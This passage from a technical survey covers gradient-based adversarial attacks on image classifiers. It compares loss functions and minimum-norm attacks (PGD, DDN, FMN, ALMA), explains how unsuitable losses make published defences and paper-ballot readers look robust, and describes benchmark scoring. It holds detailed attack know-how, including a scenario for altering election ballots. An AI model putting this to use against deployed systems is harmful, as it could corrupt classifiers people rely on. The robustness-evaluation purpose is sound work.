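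The probability margin loss nevertheless did well when Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 models trained on adversarial examples, taken from the top of public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran 100 steps of PGD, or of an improved version of it, with each loss. The probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model. It beat the best competing loss by 0.03 to 0.88 percentage points on the CIFAR models, and by an average of 1.22 points on ImageNet with the improved version.

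They suggest that probabilities help because the denominator of the softmax includes every logit, which gives the attack more directions to explore. The larger gain on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, fits this explanation. The gradient formula shows how the loss differs from cross-entropy but does not prove that it should work better.

These results seem to contradict Carlini and Wagner's comparison, in which the similar function f2 failed on more than half of the random targets. But Carlini and Wagner had to balance f2 against a distance term, so a tiny gradient at the start required an enormous c. PGD under L∞ has no distance term and uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless unless the computer rounds it to zero. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, which would keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

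The tests therefore don't show how the probability margin would perform against a defence like distillation, where rounding is the main obstacle. Yu and colleagues' 2025 comparison covered such a defence but did not include the probability margin.

Xie and colleagues also built a two-stage attack around the loss. For the first 25 steps, it either raises F_w or lowers F_y, and a restart switches from one to the other. It uses the full margin for the remaining steps. On every model, robust accuracy under this attack was within 0.4 percentage points of that under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, and the two-stage attack took 3% of the running time.

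### When targeted cross-entropy stops pushing

The table also shows that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy shrinks once the target class's logit is well above the others. This doesn't matter to an attacker looking for the smallest perturbation, since going past the decision boundary only makes the perturbation larger, but it matters to one who wants the classifier to be very confident in the wrong class.

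*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) divides a targeted attack into three phases. In the first, a class other than the target has a probability of at least 0.9. The cross-entropy gradient is then approximately the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit, so gradient descent lowers that class's logit and raises the target's. In the second phase, no class reaches 0.9, and the gradient gets weaker. In the third, the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the gradient approaches zero.

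The cross-entropy gradient shrinks gradually as the target's probability rises. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is still a tenth of its maximum size when that probability is 0.9, and a ten-thousandth when it is 0.9999.

Ozbulak and colleagues add that taking the sign of the gradient doesn't help once the gradient rounds to zero, which they say happens at about 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit single precision. That is roughly right for the component F_t − 1, the difference between two nearly equal numbers. But a small probability calculated separately can go down to about 10⁻⁴⁵ before it rounds to zero.

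They also argue that cross-entropy is faster at the start than a loss that only raises the target's logit, because it lowers the leading class at the same time. It has no such advantage over the margin loss, which has the same gradient in the first phase. In ImageNet experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues found that the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack was not much slower than the others.

### Confidence and transfer

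In Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, the attacker chooses κ, which sets how far the target's logit must be above every other before the loss stops falling. With κ = 20, the loss falls at a constant rate until that lead reaches 20. According to the table, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy would be almost zero by then.

A large lead helps when an attacker has to use a substitute network and hope that the adversarial example transfers to the real one. The two networks have slightly different decision boundaries, so an image that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the real network's.

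To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. They attacked the first with values of κ from 0 to 40 and counted how often the resulting adversarial images also fooled the second. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

Carlini and Wagner then replaced the second network with a distilled one. Adversarial examples from the ordinary network still transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. This broke defensive distillation a second time. The attack uses no gradients from the distilled network, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it. They recommend that developers test new defences against it.

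The values 20 and 40 apply only to those networks. κ is a difference between the attacked network's logits, so a difference of 20 would mean very little if those logits were 100 times larger.

Targeted attacks on large image classifiers transfer less easily. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined why cross-entropy does badly at making them transfer. They attacked ResNet-50 and tracked the average logits of 50 adversarial images. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations, then barely increased while the logits of the target and its competitors fell together.

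According to Weng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues had earlier proposed minimising −Z_t. This "logit loss" always pushes the target's logit up with the same strength, so its lead over the other classes keeps growing. Images made with it fooled a second classifier, VGG-16, much more often than those made with cross-entropy. However, the loss does not push the other classes' logits down, and they rose substantially too.

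Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but changed the logits. Their first method divides them by a fixed temperature, as Carlini and Wagner had proposed for L-BFGS on distilled networks. In a two-class attack where the target logit leads the other by 20, the cross-entropy gradient on each logit has a magnitude of 0.000000002. Dividing the logits by 5 raises this to 0.0036. In the experiments, the lead kept growing with a temperature of 5, and a temperature of 20 gave a pattern very similar to that of the logit loss.

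The second method divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a temperature. MIFPE, which came out in the same year, uses the same rescaling. Once the target class has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always 1, so its probability can't exceed 0.73 and the gradient doesn't vanish, however large the lead was before rescaling.

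The classifier computes each logit from the image's feature vector and the weight vector for that class. The third method replaces cross-entropy with a loss that reduces the angle between the feature vector and the target class's weight vector, ignoring their magnitudes. Weng and colleagues report that their methods beat earlier targeted transfer attacks on ImageNet and that combining them could improve results further.

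### What a larger lead costs in distance

An attack that has to continue after the label changes needs a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report distances only for κ = 0, so their results don't show how much larger.

For a linear classifier, it is easy to calculate how much κ lengthens the perturbation. In the four-pixel example from earlier sections, the target is 0.8 behind, and the smallest L2 perturbation that closes the gap has length 0.8/4.69, or 0.171. Gaining a lead of κ takes a length of (0.8 + κ)/4.69. With κ = 0.8, the perturbation is twice as long, at 0.341, and each further increase of 0.8 in κ adds another 0.171, as long as the pixels stay within their limits. If all the logits were 100 times larger, κ = 0.8 would add only 1% to the distance.

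A deep network need not follow this straight line. The colour-distance experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how much a larger lead increases the perturbation on ImageNet. The perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack averaged 114 for a chosen class, and 242 for any wrong class with a lead of 40. Accepting any wrong class should make the task easier, so the larger lead alone probably adds more than the difference between these figures.

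Fixed-budget attacks such as those of Weng and colleagues limit the L∞ distance in advance. Within that limit, the attacker can seek the largest possible lead, which mainly takes extra iterations. A minimum-norm attack needs a larger perturbation for every increase in the lead, so κ = 0 is the right setting for measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

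## Attacks that replace the fixed constant

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, Jérôme Rony and colleagues measured how much computation the search for c requires. They ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. Although runs could stop early, the attack averaged 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours on one graphics card.

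A single value of c would save most of this time, but on MNIST the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), depending on the image. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. When Rony and colleagues limited the attack to one value of c and 100 steps, its median perturbation on ImageNet was 0.96 instead of 0.40, even though they had tuned c and the learning rate for the dataset. Some of that increase comes from taking fewer steps.

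Later attacks avoid the search for c either by taking the distance out of the objective and limiting it with a radius around the original image, or by keeping the weighted sum and adjusting the weight during the descent.

### Projecting onto a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack needs no c because it only lowers the surrogate objective f and never trades it against distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) enforces the budget ε separately. Under L∞, each iteration is:

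δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇f), −ε, ε)

followed by clipping x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. The step size α is the most that a pixel can change in one iteration.

In the four-pixel linear classifier from earlier sections, raising the pixels closes a gap of 0.8 at the rates 4, 2, 1 and 1. With ε = 0.12 and α = 0.04, all four pixels rise to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12 above their original values. The total contribution towards the required 0.8 is 0.32, 0.64 and then 0.96, so the third step succeeds. The smallest successful change is 0.1 per pixel, but the attack does nothing to reduce the change towards that size. With ε = 0.08, the attack can contribute at most 0.64, so it fails however long it runs.

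The attacker must therefore choose ε and α carefully instead of c. If α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before the perturbation reaches size ε. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so the attack never tries the values in between. However, ε is easier to interpret than c because it is a distance. Multiplying a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which values of ε are large enough for an adversarial example to exist.

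The fixed-budget problem is also easier to solve, because its distance limit concerns only δ and a projection can enforce it. A requirement that the label must change is harder to enforce, because it depends on the network and no simple projection moves an image to the nearest misclassified one.

An attacker can find the smallest perturbation with PGD by running it repeatedly to search for the smallest ε that succeeds, which replaces the search over c with one over ε. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* tested this with a targeted version of APGD, Croce and Hein's PGD attack with automatic step sizes. Under L2, it found some of the smallest perturbations in the comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but used between 5,000 and 6,100 forward passes per image and about as many backward passes. It did badly on one MNIST network hardened against L∞ attacks, with a median distance of 3.36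 compared with 1.55 for another attack.

### Moving the radius during the attack

Rony and colleagues' own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), changes the radius at every step, so a single run both finds an adversarial example and shrinks it. For an untargeted L2 attack, each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy at the current image and scale it to length α.
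2. Add it to the current perturbation.
3. Multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial, or by 1 + γ if it isn't.
4. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it finds in any iteration. It can also round pixel values to 256 levels inside the loop, so the result is a valid stored image.

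On a linear classifier the gradient always points the same way, so only the radius would change. With a curved boundary, the direction changes too. Suppose an image has two pixels, and raising them by a and b closes the logit gap by 2a + b + 5b². The label flips when this reaches 0.5. The smallest perturbation that flips it is about (0.120, 0.149), with a length of 0.191. The table shows DDN's steps from a starting radius of 0.2, with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.1 throughout.

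| Step | Image before the step | New radius | New perturbation | Gap closed (out of 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not adversarial | 0.220 | (0.197, 0.098) | 0.540 | succeeds |
| 2 | adversarial | 0.198 | (0.167, 0.106) | 0.496 | fails |
| 3 | not adversarial | 0.218 | (0.174, 0.130) | 0.564 | succeeds |
| 4 | adversarial | 0.196 | (0.149, 0.128) | 0.507 | succeeds |
| 5 | adversarial | 0.176 | (0.128, 0.121) | 0.451 | fails |

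A perturbation of length 0.198 fails in step 2, but a shorter one succeeds in step 4, because the direction has turned towards the second pixel in the meantime. If the attack had kept to its first direction, it would have needed a length of 0.205. (The trace starts each step from the rescaled perturbation, as the paper's text describes. The printed pseudocode adds each step to the unscaled one.)

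Once the direction settles, the radius moves back and forth across the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply it by 1 − γ², which is 0.9975 at the paper's setting of γ = 0.05, so the radius slowly shrinks. Rony and colleagues chose this γ so that 100 decreases would reduce the starting radius of 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find a change of one brightness level in one pixel.

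Cross-entropy causes fewer problems here than in a weighted sum. The radius depends only on the label, so it doesn't matter that the cross-entropy of the true class can grow without limit. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length also removes the effect of its size, but this doesn't help if the gradient has already rounded to zero.

The original comparison attacked ordinarily trained networks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median L2 distance of untargeted attacks. Each heading shows the number of steps, and for Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) also the number of values of c. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of the images.

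| Dataset | C&W, 9 × 10,000 | C&W, 1 × 100 | DDN, 100 | DDN, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 0.398 | 0.959 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the full search on MNIST and did better on the other two datasets. The ImageNet run took less than ten minutes. Rony and colleagues tuned the short C&W runs for each dataset but used the same DDN settings throughout, which makes DDN's advantage over those runs more convincing.

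In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the full C&W search remained slightly better than DDN, with an average distance of 0.280 against 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 steps. The short C&W run did worst on difficult targets. For the hardest target on MNIST, it succeeded on 31.7% of images, while DDN succeeded on all of them in 100 steps.

Because DDN needs less computation, it was also practical to run during training. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network on DDN's adversarial examples, and it kept 87.2% accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 1.5. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained on L∞ PGD examples kept 67.3%. The comparison favours DDN because the test used L2 perturbations, which Madry and colleagues had not trained against.

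### Other norms and a better starting radius

DDN doesn't extend well to other norms, because it always rescales the perturbation to the full radius. Under L0, for example, rescaling a perturbation can't make it change fewer pixels. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) replaced the rescaling with a projection, which leaves the perturbation unchanged if it is already within the radius. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), works with L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It also uses the margin between logits instead of cross-entropy.

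FMN sets the radius by one of three rules:

- If it hasn't found an adversarial example yet, ε = ‖δ‖_p + L/‖∇L‖_q, where L is the remaining logit gap and q denotes the dual norm.
- If it has found one but the current image isn't adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current image is adversarial, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, or uses the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

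The first rule applies the dual-norm formula from the section on distances, so for the four-pixel linear classifier it gives exactly the smallest distance that closes the gap. On the curved two-pixel example it gives 0.224, while the smallest distance is 0.191. This error doesn't matter much, because the other two rules correct the radius later.

FMN then takes a gradient step of L2 length α, projects the result onto the ball of the current radius and clips the pixels. In the four-pixel example, a step with α = 1 proposes changes of (0.853, 0.426, 0.213, 0.213). Projecting these onto the L1 ball of radius 0.2 gives (0.2, 0, 0, 0), the best L1 solution. Projecting them onto the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the best L∞ solution. With α = 0.1, the step would raise the last two pixels by only 0.021, so the L∞ attack would need several more steps. On real images, where the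 step is spread over thousands of pixels, Pintor and colleagues used starting values of α from 10 to 1,000 for L∞ and from 1 to 10 for the other norms.

Under L1, FMN projects and then clips. Croce and Hein showed that this two-stage method can leave part of the budget unused.

FMN reduces both α and γ along a cosine curve during the run, whereas DDN reduces only α. DDN's radius therefore changes by 5% per step until the end, while FMN's final adjustments are around 0.01%.

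Pintor and colleagues compared untargeted versions of the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset and recorded the median L2 distance after 1,000 forward passes. They counted failures as infinite distances, which avoids the misleading averages in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives. The first figure in each cell of the table uses the best of several settings for each image, and the second uses the same settings for all images.

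| Network | C&W | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 / 1.63 | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.41 / 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 4.22 / 5.15 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| MNIST, trained for provable L∞ robustness | failed | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

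"Failed" means that C&W found no adversarial example for at least half of the images. Its search was set to try nine values of c, with 250 steps for each, so after 1,000 passes it could be less than halfway through. The table therefore shows what each attack achieves with limited computation, and C&W might do much better with more.

Under L2, with the same settings for every image, DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on three of these five networks, so FMN isn't clearly better for that norm. FMN's main contribution is to the other norms, where neither DDN nor the L2 version of C&W applies.

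The choice of settings still matters, most of all for sparse attacks. On the MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, FMN changed a median of 9 pixels with the best settings for each image, but 33 with the same settings for every image.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, after tuning both attacks' step sizes on 20 images. FMN succeeded more often in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. Under L2, with ε = 0.15, it fooled ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images, against 61.7% for PGD. FMN did this well even though it spends part of its run adjusting the radius, which might have given PGD the advantage at a budget chosen in advance.

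### Tuning the settings automatically

The best step size, loss and optimiser can differ between networks, so a default configuration may make one network look more robust than another only because it suits that network less well. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) made FMN's loss, step-size schedule and update rule interchangeable. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings. For each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, they proceed as follows:

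1. Run the attack on a validation set with several random settings, and record the median distance each time.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the median distance for untried settings and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Run the attack with the settings that promise the greatest expected improvement, and refit the model with the result.
4. After a fixed number of trials, keep the settings with the smallest median distance.

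They then rank the combinations and attack the network with the best ones. The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and is also the distance at which half the images become adversarial.

Mura and colleagues changed two parts of FMN. They dropped the dual-norm estimate and started with an unlimited radius, because the estimate needs an extra gradient whenever the attack uses a loss other than the margin. In preliminary experiments, the estimate had sped up the first steps but did not change the final result much. They also replaced the L2-scaled step with the best step of size 1 in the chosen norm. For L∞, this step is the sign of the gradient, which moves every pixel by the same amount and removes the need for an α in the hundreds.

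Mura and colleagues re-evaluated 12 robust models and report that the tuned attack found smaller perturbations. The method brings back repeated optimisation. Testing 12 combinations with 30 trials each, for example, would mean running the attack on the validation set 360 times. However, the tuning is done once per network, whereas the search for c is done for every image.

### Turning APGD into a minimum-norm attack

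Scionis and colleagues applied FMN's moving radius to APGD, which had been one of the best attacks under L1 and L∞ but needed a separate run for each ε. Their version, APGD-min, sets its first radius from the dual-norm estimate. It then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far when an attack succeeds, and enlarges the radius when one fails. These adjustments become smaller following a cosine curve.

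APGD-min changes its step size in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 0.20 to 0.18, a step of 0.05 becomes 0.045, so the attack doesn't overshoot the smaller region. At checkpoints, it also halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example. Under L1, it keeps APGD's exact projection onto the budget and the pixel limits, so it avoids FMN's problem with unused budget.

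Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of attacks by repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that improved the combined result most per query. Forward and backward passes counted equally as queries. With 4,000 queries per image, APGD-min received 80% of them under L∞, 73% under L1 and 40% under L2. These shares depend on what the other attacks in the pool had already found, so they don't measure how good APGD-min is on its own. The study also didn't compare APGD-min with C&W.

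It is still unclear which loss APGD-min should use. Under all three norms, the ensembles included one version with cross-entropy and another with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which suggests that each finds perturbations the other misses.

### Updating the weight during the run

An attacker can also keep the weighted sum, rather than replace c with a radius, and change the weight during the descent. The simplest way is a fixed schedule. *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022), which alters training images while preserving their class, raises the weight on class preservation from 1.6 to 10 in five steps. But a fixed schedule changes the weight whether or not the condition is already satisfied.

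Primal-dual methods do take account of it. They treat the weight as a second variable, the multiplier μ, and raise it while the image is still correctly classified and lower it once the image is adversarial. The one-pixel example from the first section shows how this does the work of c. There the distance was δ², the remaining gap was 0.6 − 2δ, and c had to be at least 0.3. Suppose the attack alternates between two updates:

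δ ← the value that minimises δ² + μ · (0.6 − 2δ), which is δ = μ

μ ← μ + 0.25 · (0.6 − 2δ)

| Round | μ | δ | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.2625 | 0.2625 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.0375 |

The gap halves in every round, and μ approaches 0.3, the threshold for c. If μ started at 0.5, the gap would be negative and μ would fall towards 0.3. The margin here has no cut-off at zero, so only one weight gives the smallest successful perturbation, and the updates converge to it without restarting the descent.

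The multiplier μ has its own step size, 0.25 in the example. With a step size of 1, μ would alternate between 0 and 0.6 and never settle. On a network, the attack can't solve for the best δ in each round, so it takes a gradient step instead, and the step sizes for δ and μ have to be chosen to work together.

Matyasko and Chau's *PDPGD* (2021) combines such primal-dual updates with a proximal step, which handles the distance separately from the loss, as soft-thresholding does in the elastic-net attack. The proximal step lets the attack work with norms whose gradients are of little use, including L0. In Scionis and colleagues' L2 ensembles, a related primal-dual attack without the proximal step received 35% of the queries at a budget of 4,000 and 51% at 12,000, where it received more than any other attack. DDN was also in the L2 pool but received no queries.

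### The augmented Lagrangian attack

An augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows faster than the constraint violation, which helps the attack reach the boundary while the multiplier μ is still too small. In the standard form, an inner loop minimises the sum almost completely before each update of μ. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* found this too slow to compete with other attacks, so its attack, ALMA, updates both the image and μ at every step.

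Let y be DLR with its sign reversed, so that it is negative only when the attack has succeeded. ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty P(y):

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0

P(y) = μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0

The parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. At each step, the attack computes the slope of P at the current y and moves μ part of the way towards it. For logits of 8, 5 and 2, where the first belongs to the true class, y is 0.5. If μ and ρ are both 1, the slope is 2.125. With a smoothing factor of 0.9, the new μ is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 2.125, or about 1.11. If the attack had instead succeeded, with y = −0.5, the slope would be about 0.44 and μ would fall to about 0.94. At the boundary, where y is 0, the slope equals μ, so μ stops changing.

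Without smoothing, μ can jump so high that the penalty dominates the distance, as happens when c is too large. In an attack on one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA still has settings that affect its results. Every ten steps, if it has found no adversarial example and y has fallen by less than 5%, it multiplies ρ by 1.2. Increasing ρ faster makes success more likely but tends to leave a larger perturbation. The attacker must also choose the length of the first step, and about a tenth of the expected final distance typically works well. Choosing this length requires some knowledge of the distance metric, but not a separate search for each image.

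The table compares median L2 distances for untargeted attacks. The ImageNet row is the geometric mean of the medians for three networks.

| Network | C&W, 9 × 1,000 | C&W, 9 × 10,000 | ALMA, 100 | ALMA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 attacks | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | 3.32 | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
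| MNIST, trained for provable L∞ robustness | failed | failed | 4.96 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, three networks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks and the first two MNIST networks, ALMA's 1,000 steps improved on the full search by at most about 10%, so the main gain there is speed. On the last two MNIST networks, the gain goes beyond speed. For the network with provable robustness, C&W succeeded on fewer than 3% of images even with 90,000 steps per image, while ALMA reached 100% with 1,000 steps. ALMA's 100-step run succeeded on 98.9% of images, but with a median almost four times as large, so short runs aren't reliable on such networks either.

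ALMA works with any distance that has usable gradients, but it doesn't always find the smallest perturbations. Under L1 on ImageNet, its median perturbation was 12.1 after 1,000 steps, while FMN's was 7.6, though FMN succeeded on only 94% of images. Under LPIPS, the distance between network features, C&W with nine values of c found smaller perturbations than ALMA on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with medians of 0.0050 and 0.0064 compared with ALMA's 0.0101 and 0.0182. C&W used about eight times as many passes, but a search over c can still be worthwhile when the attacker has time.

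In the experiments with colour distance, Zhao and colleagues' alternating attack, which did best in their own comparison, found a median CIEDE2000 distance of 3.42 on ImageNet, against 1.39 for C&W and 0.63 for ALMA. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* attributes the larger distance to errors in Zhao and colleagues' code for the CIEDE2000 formula, which produced wrong distances and gradients. The colour distances they reported for their own attacks may therefore be wrong too.

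## How the choices change measured robustness

A weak attack makes measured robust accuracy too high, but the size of the error is usually unknown because the true robust accuracy is unknown. But if the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, the true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that can output more than one class, so any accuracy measured in such a test is due to the attack failing.

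### Ballot readers that seemed immune to any change

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared cross-entropy with a margin loss in attacks on classifiers that read paper ballots. Each classifier decides whether a 40 × 50 pixel scan of one bubble is blank or marked. They trained six kinds of model on clear marks only, and the same six on a set that also contained artificial borderline marks. They then attacked each of the 12 classifiers with APGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles, once with each loss.

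The table gives robust accuracy for four of the classifiers. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and CaiT is a vision transformer. The budgets are L∞ distances, so at 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image.

| Classifier and training marks | Loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
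| | margin | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline | cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline | cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | margin | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, with borderline | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.9% | 9.0% | 0% |
| | margin | 100% | 49.9% | 9.2% | 0% |

Five of the 12 classifiers kept some accuracy at ε = 255/255 when the attack used cross-entropy, but none did when it used the margin loss. With cross-entropy, VGG-16's accuracy also rises from 0% to 45.3% as the budget ε grows, which is another sign that the attack overstates robustness. True robust accuracy can never rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at 64/255 is also allowed at 255/255.

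Mahmood and colleagues describe their repair as a modified difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The original DLR needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the untargeted margin without a cut-off. With two classes, the cross-entropy of the true class is softplus(Z_w − Z_y), where Z_y is the true class's logit and Z_w the wrong one's. This always rises with the margin, so in exact arithmetic the two losses would change every pixel in the same direction. The differences in the table should therefore come from rounding. For one image with a zero gradient, the logits were about 49 and −49, and the computer stored the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0.

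These networks became this confident through ordinary training on an easy task, with no added defence. Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report the problem in undefended classifiers. An attack that uses cross-entropy can therefore make a network look more robust than it is, even if its developer never tried to hide gradients.

In an election, even a high robust accuracy may not be enough. Mahmood and colleagues describe a two-candidate race with a two-point margin, in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries an altered bubble for the losing candidate and the classifier misreads 10% of them, that candidate can win. Printing and scanning weaken the attack, though. At 16/255, digitally perturbed blank bubbles always fooled the three-layer convolutional network and VGG-16, but never did after printing and scanning. Mahmood and colleagues did not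 adapt the attack to printing, scanning or the noise filter they added, so a better-adapted attack might do more damage.

### Published defences that failed under a different loss

Researchers have also overestimated the robustness of defences by attacking them with an unsuitable loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 published defences again and reduced the accuracy of each to substantially below the claimed figure. Changing the loss was central to several of these attacks.

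Verma and Swami's defence trains several networks, each to separate one group of classes from the rest, and picks the class whose error-correcting code is closest to their combined outputs. The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be right. At a distance of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier has to give them all the same label, which is correct for only a tenth of the images if the ten classes are equally common.

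The cause was in the code, which applied a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax to each network's output, then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and accuracy fell below 5%. The new loss and the simpler code accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

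Rounding seems to explain only part of the measured robustness of another defence, by Pang and colleagues. Their network maps each image to a list of features and chooses the class whose fixed centre is nearest. The original attacks used the negative distances to the centres as logits and applied cross-entropy. The largest logit was then close to 0 and the others close to −200, much as in defensive distillation. But dividing the logits by a large constant, which had been enough to make attacks on distilled networks work again, only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%.

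Tramèr and colleagues dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of a wrong class. They tried every wrong class as the target, and the model's accuracy fell below 0.5%. They leave open whether the margin loss would have worked as well.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend "consistent" losses, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. An inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser, as Robey and colleagues' example with 1,000 classes shows, but in practice it can still be good enough. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked it by averaging the three networks' probabilities and applying cross-entropy. They knew this loss was inconsistent with the majority vote but tried it first because it was simple. The attack reduced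 EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

Other evaluations overestimated robustness even though the loss was adequate. One defence trains a group of networks to differ in their predictions for the incorrect classes. Its developers reported 48% accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.01, but their attacks ran for only ten iterations. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of iterations lowered it further, to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times reduced accuracy to 7%, and adding the Brendel & Bethge attack eventually reduced it to zero.

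The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so its logits jump whenever the image changes slightly, and a gradient is valid only in a tiny region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues kept cross-entropy as the loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at every step. Under this attack, an adversarially trained version of the network had 0.16% accuracy, compared with the 50.0% its developers had claimed.

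### How AttackBench scores an attack

Each of these case studies compares a weak attack with a better one on a single model. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues that showed how much versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack differ, systematically compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original developers' code.

AttackBench wraps each model in a counter that stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image. The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example from any point in the run, whereas many libraries return the last one. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget have to search for the smallest ε that works, and every pass in that search counts towards the limit.

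To score an attack on one model, Cinà and colleagues pool the results of all the attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. They plot robust accuracy against ε for the attack and for the pool, inside a rectangle that is as tall as the model's accuracy on unaltered images and extends from zero to the ε at which the pool's curve reaches zero. The score is the area of the rectangle above the attack's curve divided by the area above the pool's curve. They average this score over several models.

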